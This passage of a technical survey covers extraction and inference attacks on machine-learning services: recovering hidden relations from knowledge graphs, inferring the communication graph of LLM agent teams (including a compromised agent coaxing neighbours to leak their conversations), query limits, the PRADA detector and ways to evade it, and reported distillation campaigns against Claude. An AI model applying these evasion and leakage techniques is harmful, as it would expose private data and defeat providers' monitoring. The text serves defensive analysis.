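| Decoy columns | 10.1 | 25.5 | 18.0 | 58.4 |
| Decoys and same identifier | 12.7 | 24.8 | 9.1 | 52.9 |

The harm to ordinary users was small. Scores for word overlap with reference answers stayed between 27 and 29 out of 100 in every row of the table, though word overlap is a crude measure of quality.

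The decoys work mainly by hiding real relations among false ones. With both changes, Qwen3 still revealed 53% of the relations, along with about ten false ones for each real one. An attacker with another source of information could pick out some of the real ones. The attack in this test didn't adapt to the decoys, and an attacker who knew which columns were false might avoid them.

Limiting what reaches the prompt also helped. Masking names and account details cut GRASP's F1 with GPT-4o-mini from 66.1% to 40.5%, and dropping records only loosely related to the question cut it to 42.9%. Screening queries for suspicious intent left it at 47% or more, and limiting how often a user could send queries made almost no difference. Another method, based on differential privacy, added noise to Qwen3's choice of words. At a moderate setting, GRASP kept 93% of its F1, while the quality score for ordinary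 answers fell by 14%.

### Recovering deleted relations without a model

An owner may publish a knowledge graph with the sensitive relations deleted. Bouguerra, Harrouche and colleagues (2026), in *Link Inference Attack on Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graphs*, found that an attacker can infer the deleted relations from the rest of the graph. Because there is no model to query, limiting queries or adding noise to the answers can't help.

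The experiments used FB15k-237, a subset of Freebase with 14,541 entities and 310,116 facts. In one test, the genres of some films were deleted. The attacker still knew the genres of about 70% of the films and trained a classifier on those films, using features such as how many links each entity has and how many neighbours a film and a genre share.

The study's most striking result is an AUC of 0.999, with an average precision of 0.949 compared with 0.030 for random guessing. But the candidates in that test were pairs that appear together in some published fact. This definition would exclude a film and a genre connected only by the deleted relation, so the test provides little evidence about the facts an owner would most want to hide.

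A second test is more realistic because the attacker has to build a list of possible answers for each film. The table shows how often the attack ranked a correct answer first.

| Deleted relation | Entities tested | Correct answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Genre of a film | 563 | 74.1% |
| Award nominee | 112 | 45.5% |
| Specialisation of a profession | 3 | 0% |

Three cases are too few to draw any conclusion from about rare relations. The genre result also needs a better baseline than random guessing. The classifier's inputs include how often each genre occurs among the known films, and a film can have several genres, so always guessing the most common genre might do quite well.

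### What an outsider can see of a team of agents

In a multi-agent system, several language models with different roles work together on a task. A planner might send its plan to a programmer, which sends code to a tester, which writes the final answer. The communication graph has an edge from each sender to each of its recipients. Developers spend effort and computing power on finding a good graph, and an attacker who knows the graph can target the most influential agent.

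An outsider normally sees only a team's final answer. *MASLeak* was an early attempt to extract a system's design from such answers. Some attackers may also obtain the agents' messages, for example through a memory leak, in order but without the names of senders and recipients. Others may control one agent and read everything it receives.

*CIA* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the final answer. Its queries get the agents to pass along earlier agents' work, so that the final answer contains most of it. The attack then compares the agents' outputs, because an agent's output tends to resemble the messages it received. But resemblance also has other causes, as it does between linked nodes in a homophilic graph. All the agents are working on the same task and may run on the same model, so CIA learns to separate what all the outputs share from what only some of them share. Without this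 step, its AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.63.

With it, the average AUC was 0.87 over three methods of designing teams and four sets of tasks. The highest was 0.99.

### Would a guess have done as well?

The teams in these tests were small, with three to seven agents on average, and their graphs were dense. A team of five agents in a known order has ten possible edges from an earlier agent to a later one. Teams designed by the AGP method for the maths problems in GSM8K used 8.45 of these edges on average. Guessing all ten would give a precision of 84.5%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.92, compared with CIA's 0.79.

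The table repeats this calculation for other teams, using the published averages. MMLU tests general knowledge and HumanEval tests programming.

| Design method and tasks | Agents | Average edges | Possible edges | CIA's F1 | F1 from guessing every possible edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Designer, MMLU | 7 | 8.99 | 21 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| G-Designer, GSM8K | 5 | 8.19 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| AGP, MMLU | 6 | 10.87 | 15 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
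| AGP, GSM8K | 5 | 8.45 | 10 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| AGP, HumanEval | 6 | 11.54 | 15 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

Among the eight combinations with a fixed team size, CIA beats the guess only for G-Designer on MMLU. The guess requires the number of agents and their order, which CIA's first stage already provides. Wu and colleagues compare their attack only with language models asked to judge which agents communicate, so they don't rule out guessing from typical designs.

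The highest AUC, 0.99, comes from the smallest teams. A third design method, ARG-Designer, built them for GSM8K, with an average of 3.07 agents and 3.14 edges. If three agents work in a known order and every agent's work must reach the last agent, only three graphs are possible, and nearly all these teams had the graph with all three edges. Since so few edges from earlier to later agents are missing, the AUC presumably also counts possible edges from later to earlier agents, which the order alone rules out. If CIA's other AUCs were calculated in the same way, predicting edges from the order alone would give an AUC of about 0.93 for AGP on GSM8K, compared with CIA's 0.88.

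### Attacking from inside the team

*Web Weaver* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker controls one agent, as could happen in a joint project where each university runs its own. It also assumes that the attacker knows which agents take part and has example conversations from teams whose graphs are known. These assumptions are much stronger than assuming access only to final answers.

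The attacker first trains a program to recognise each agent by its writing. The program's F1 was between 0.88 and 0.98 on four sets of tasks, so removing names from messages does little to hide the sender. The attacker can then tell which agents write to the one under the attacker's control. In the active version of the attack, that agent also gets its neighbours to pass on their own conversations, and the process repeats until it finds no new agents. The active attack's F1 for the whole graph ranged from 0.87 to 1.00, and the attack remained accurate in teams of 5 to 20 agents.

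The passive version of the attack only reads the controlled agent's inbox. In a team of ten, that agent belongs to nine of the 45 possible pairs, and a diffusion model trained on the example graphs fills in the other 36. F1 was between 0.79 and 0.82, but the attack relies on teams having typical designs. Xiong and colleagues don't report how well the diffusion model does without the inbox, so the result doesn't show how much can be inferred from the messages themselves.

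### Showing outsiders a different graph

Two defences are designed to make the visible text fit a false graph. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents MIRAGE, which lets the agents work along the real graph but prepares a separate version of their outputs for outsiders. In that version, it adds signs of communication between agents that don't communicate and paraphrases outputs to weaken traces of real edges.

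The table shows CIA's scores against teams designed by G-Designer. The scores without a defence come from CIA's own paper, so small differences may reflect separate runs.

| Tasks | AUC before | AUC with MIRAGE | F1 before | F1 with MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| HumanEval | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

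He and colleagues describe the loss of task accuracy as minor. But MIRAGE keeps the same agents in the same order, so it doesn't affect an outsider who learns the order and guesses every possible edge. On GSM8K that guess would still have an F1 of 0.90.

MIRAGE also can't help if the original messages leak. *Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker already has these messages in order. Its defence adds fake edges and sends real messages along them, so a leaked transcript contains the false evidence too. To limit the harm, it chooses messages that barely change the recipient's response.

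The researchers tested teams arranged as chains, trees and stars, usually with up to three fake edges. CIA's F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.62, and when GPT-5.4 tried to infer the graph from the messages, its F1 fell from 0.62 to below 0.38. Three fake edges added about 1,000 tokens. Changes in task accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.4. In 16 of 18 settings, the researchers could rule out a loss of more than five points. The two exceptions were star-shaped teams answering difficult science questions.

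False alarms alone could account for much of the measured drop in F1, even if the attacker still finds every real edge. For example, a chain of five agents has four edges, and an attacker who found all four but also accepted three fake ones would have an F1 of 0.73.

Cheung and colleagues also tested attackers who first tried to remove fake messages, either by measuring their similarity to the task or by asking a language model. Both filters discarded many real messages, and CIA's F1 fell further, to about 0.5. Neither filter used the shape of the graph, but an attacker who knew that teams are usually chains, trees or stars could look for the simple shape that best fits the evidence and treat the remaining edges as fake. In a test on MetaGPT, a team of four agents that writes software, the defence again made inference harder and left the pass rate almost unchanged, at 73.3% compared with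 73.4%. But MetaGPT's workflow is public, so an attacker who recognised the system could look up its graph.

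## Query limits and monitoring: what they prevent

Limiting how often a user could send queries did almost nothing to protect the knowledge graphs, presumably because that attack needed at most ten queries per entity. Other attacks need millions of queries, so whether a limit helps depends on the attack method and on how many accounts the attacker has.

### How many queries each method needs

The table compares the methods, with query counts based on the original papers. The last two columns show how long each attack would take if the service allowed 1,000 queries a day per account.

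| Method | Target | Queries | One account | 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Cora, 2,708 nodes | 2,708 | 3 days | Under a day |
| Measuring influence with LinkTeller | 500 nodes of a larger graph | 501, each covering all 500 nodes | Under a day | Under a day |
| Training a surrogate | GNN with five layers, 512 values per node | 100 | Under a day | Under a day |
| Finding a language model's hidden width | OpenAI's ada, width 1,024 | Under 2 million | Up to 5.5 years | Up to 2 days |
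| Exact recovery | One hidden layer of 128 neurons | 3 million | 8 years | 3 days |
| Exact recovery | Eight hidden layers of 8 neurons | 209 million | 572 years | 7 months |

The width figure comes from the 2024 tests by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues. The figures for exact recovery come from Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, and from Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues. At 1,000 queries a day, a method that needed a million queries would take one account 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years.

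An attacker can compare all 3.7 million pairs of nodes in Cora after three days of queries, because comparing the answers offline takes no further queries. Checking one suspected link takes only two queries, and no usable limit can prevent that.

How long an influence attack takes under a daily query limit depends on what the service counts as a query. If the service counted every node in a LinkTeller submission, the attack would use 250,500 queries and take about eight months. Even then, finding one person's neighbours would take only two submissions, or 1,000 queries, which fits within one day's limit.

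The number of queries an attack needs also depends on how many scores each answer includes. Finding ada's width took so many queries only because OpenAI's interface returned five scores at a time. If it had returned all the scores, the attack would have taken two days.

A query limit that delays an attack by several years can in effect prevent it, because owners replace their models and an attacker can't combine answers from different versions. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would therefore, in practice, stop an attacker with one account from recovering a model exactly or finding its width through a restricted interface. It would barely delay an attacker who compares answers or trains a surrogate.

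An attacker with a thousand accounts can run every attack up to 1,000 times faster. Of the attacks in the table, only the one on the eight-layer network would then take more than a few days. An attacker can also get around a cap on each account's total queries by opening another account. An owner who relies on edge differential privacy has to count queries across all accounts, because attackers can pool the answers.

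### Copying a GNN with 100 queries

Podhajski and colleagues designed their attack for services that allow very few queries and return only labels. The attack treats a GNN as a backbone, which turns each node's features and edges into an embedding, and a head, which turns the embedding into a class. The attacker builds the backbone without querying the target and uses the queries only to train the head.

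For models that accept new nodes, the backbone is a GCN with random weights. Even without training, message passing produces embeddings that tend to differ between classes. In earlier research that Podhajski and colleagues cite, a classifier using such embeddings was 93.3% accurate on a graph from Reddit, compared with 94.0% with a trained backbone. On Cora, the gap was 13 points. For models tied to one fixed graph, the attacker therefore first trains the backbone with self-supervised learning, which needs no labels.

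The attacker then groups the embeddings into one cluster per query and queries the node nearest each cluster's centre. This spreads the queries across different kinds of node and avoids wasting them on near-duplicates.

The table shows fidelity in percent after 100 queries to a five-layer GraphSAGE model. WikiCS is a graph of Wikipedia articles about computer science.

| Graph | Ordinary surrogate, random queries | Random backbone, random queries | Random backbone, chosen queries |
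|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 47.0 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| Coauthor-CS | 74.5 | 74.5 | 79.2 |
| CoauthorPhysics | 91.1 | 87.8 | 92.7 |
| Photo | 83.3 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| WikiCS | 71.0 | 71.4 | 73.6 |

On Reddit, most of the improvement came from the backbone. On CoauthorPhysics, an ordinary surrogate trained on 100 random answers was nearly as good, so the small query budget was not much of an obstacle there. With ten queries, the attack reached 69.6% fidelity against a GAT on Cora, compared with 39.0% for an ordinary surrogate.

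The paper overstates how many queries the method saves. It reports 91% accuracy on CoauthorPhysics with 100 queries and says the best earlier method needed about 5,000. But in its results, an earlier method reached 90.6% with 100 queries when it used the same type of surrogate, although that method also received embeddings.

The CoauthorPhysics model is 96% accurate, so its 100 answers contain about four mistakes. An attacker who labelled the same 100 nodes by hand would probably get a similar surrogate.

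Deliberately returning some wrong labels did little to stop the attack. When the service changed 10% of its labels at random, the surrogate's accuracy on CoauthorPhysics fell only from 91.2% to 90.0%, while ordinary customers would have received a wrong label about one time in ten.

The attack requires an unlabelled graph from the same source as the target's training data. Without one, a small query budget is a serious obstacle. An attack by Zhuang and colleagues generates its own graphs and was designed to use 25,000 query nodes. When it was limited to 100 nodes, its fidelity was 54.9% on CoauthorPhysics and 19.5% on Reddit.

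### How a detector recognises an attack

An owner can also monitor queries for signs of an attack. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed the detector that *GraphIP-Bench* later tested on GNNs. The detector analyzes a client's queries together. For each new query, it measures the distance to the nearest stored query from the same client that received the same label. In ordinary use, these distances should roughly follow a normal distribution.

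Many attacks create new queries by altering old ones in fixed steps, which produces a different pattern of distances. One attack from that period changed each pixel's brightness by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 784-pixel images, each new image is about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the old one, so a chart of the distances has a spike at 2.8.

Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes. It raises an alarm if the statistic is below a threshold the owner sets. On a classifier of handwritten digits, it detected two attacks within 140 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms.

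The threshold was harder to set for a traffic-sign classifier. At 0.87, PRADA missed one attack completely. At 0.94, it caught that attack but raised many false alarms when the queries imitated a car repeatedly photographing the same sign as it approached, because those photographs are also unusually similar to one another.

Later tests found larger gaps in PRADA's detection. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to an attack that sends natural images from another dataset. In *ES Attack* (2020), PRADA flagged none of 300,000 artificial images and responded too slowly for a commercial service.

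An attacker can also send dummy queries to restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take at least 3 to 10 extra queries for each useful one, and several simple ways of generating the dummies failed. Combined with a query limit, the detector could make such an attack several times slower.

Splitting queries between accounts is easier, because PRADA examines each client separately. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could send 100,000 queries without triggering a test. Even with one account, the 100-query attack on GNNs would finish before the first test.

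Some link-inference attacks should be much easier to notice than others. Attacks that compare answers send one normal query per node, as a customer would to get predictions for the whole graph. Attacks that measure influence resubmit almost identical data hundreds of times, which should stand out in an account's records. A monitor could therefore catch influence attacks that a limit on submissions would let through. Exact recovery should also be easy to notice, because it involves long series of inputs that differ by tiny amounts.

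### Copying campaigns that used thousands of accounts

Reports from 2026 on campaigns to copy commercial language models show how query limits and monitoring perform against attackers with thousands of accounts. The attackers aimed to reproduce a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. They did not try to recover an architecture or a private graph.

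According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in a letter seen by Reuters (*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributed over 151 million request-and-answer exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and described campaigns by several other companies.

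| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in total |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 26 a day |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Under 860 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 a day |

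Going by these averages, a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account would not have stopped any of the campaigns, though some accounts may have sent far more than the average. With a limit of 100, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts on its busiest day. That may not be much of an obstacle, since Anthropic describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

Monitoring was more effective when it compared accounts with each other. A request for a careful data analysis looks harmless on its own, but Anthropic found variations of such prompts arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. But when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

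Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude and used some of the answers for training. A detector that looks for unnatural queries can't catch these requests, because they come from real users. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, so it didn't need to send any queries for that part of its training data.

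Attackers can also divide their queries between providers. According to MeriTalk, US security agencies reported in September that the companies had spread their activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to make it harder to detect. No single provider would then see all the queries, which is one reason for providers to share information about suspicious accounts.

The accusations are disputed. TechRadar reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied similar claims by the US government. Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, formerly of a SenseTime research institute, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. He called the June allegations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and said distillation is common in the industry. Alibaba had not responded to their newspaper, the Global Times, when the article appeared.

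Outsiders can't check the counts or the attributions, which rest largely on Anthropic's own records. Anthropic also has an interest because it competes with the accused firms and cites the campaigns to support export controls. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector overall. But for judging query limits, the number of accounts matters more than who controlled them.

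### What limits and monitoring cost ordinary customers

Strict limits are hardest on honest customers with a lot of data. A bank that checks 500,000 payments a day can't use a service that limits each account to 1,000 queries, but an attacker can make 500,000 queries by spreading them over 500 fraudulent accounts.

Customers who send more queries also trigger more false alarms. At one threshold in the traffic-sign tests, PRADA raised an alarm in 0.6% of blocks of 50 ordinary queries. At that rate, a customer who sent 50,000 queries a day would trigger about six false alarms daily. The provider couldn't block the account each time without making the service unusable, but the alarms would serve no purpose if it ignored them.

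Identity checks make it harder to open thousands of accounts, but they also inconvenience legitimate users. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters exploited those routes most often. Bans can also affect innocent people, because some campaigns used access keys stolen from legitimate companies, and resellers mixed requests meant to copy a model with requests from unrelated customers.

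An owner can reduce the burden by setting limits for each verified organisation. The bank could then contract for 500,000 queries a day, while new and unverified accounts would have a much lower limit. This would slow attacks that need millions of queries, unless the attacker could obtain many verified identities. It would not stop a verified customer from comparing the answers for two people or training a surrogate on answers it had paid for.
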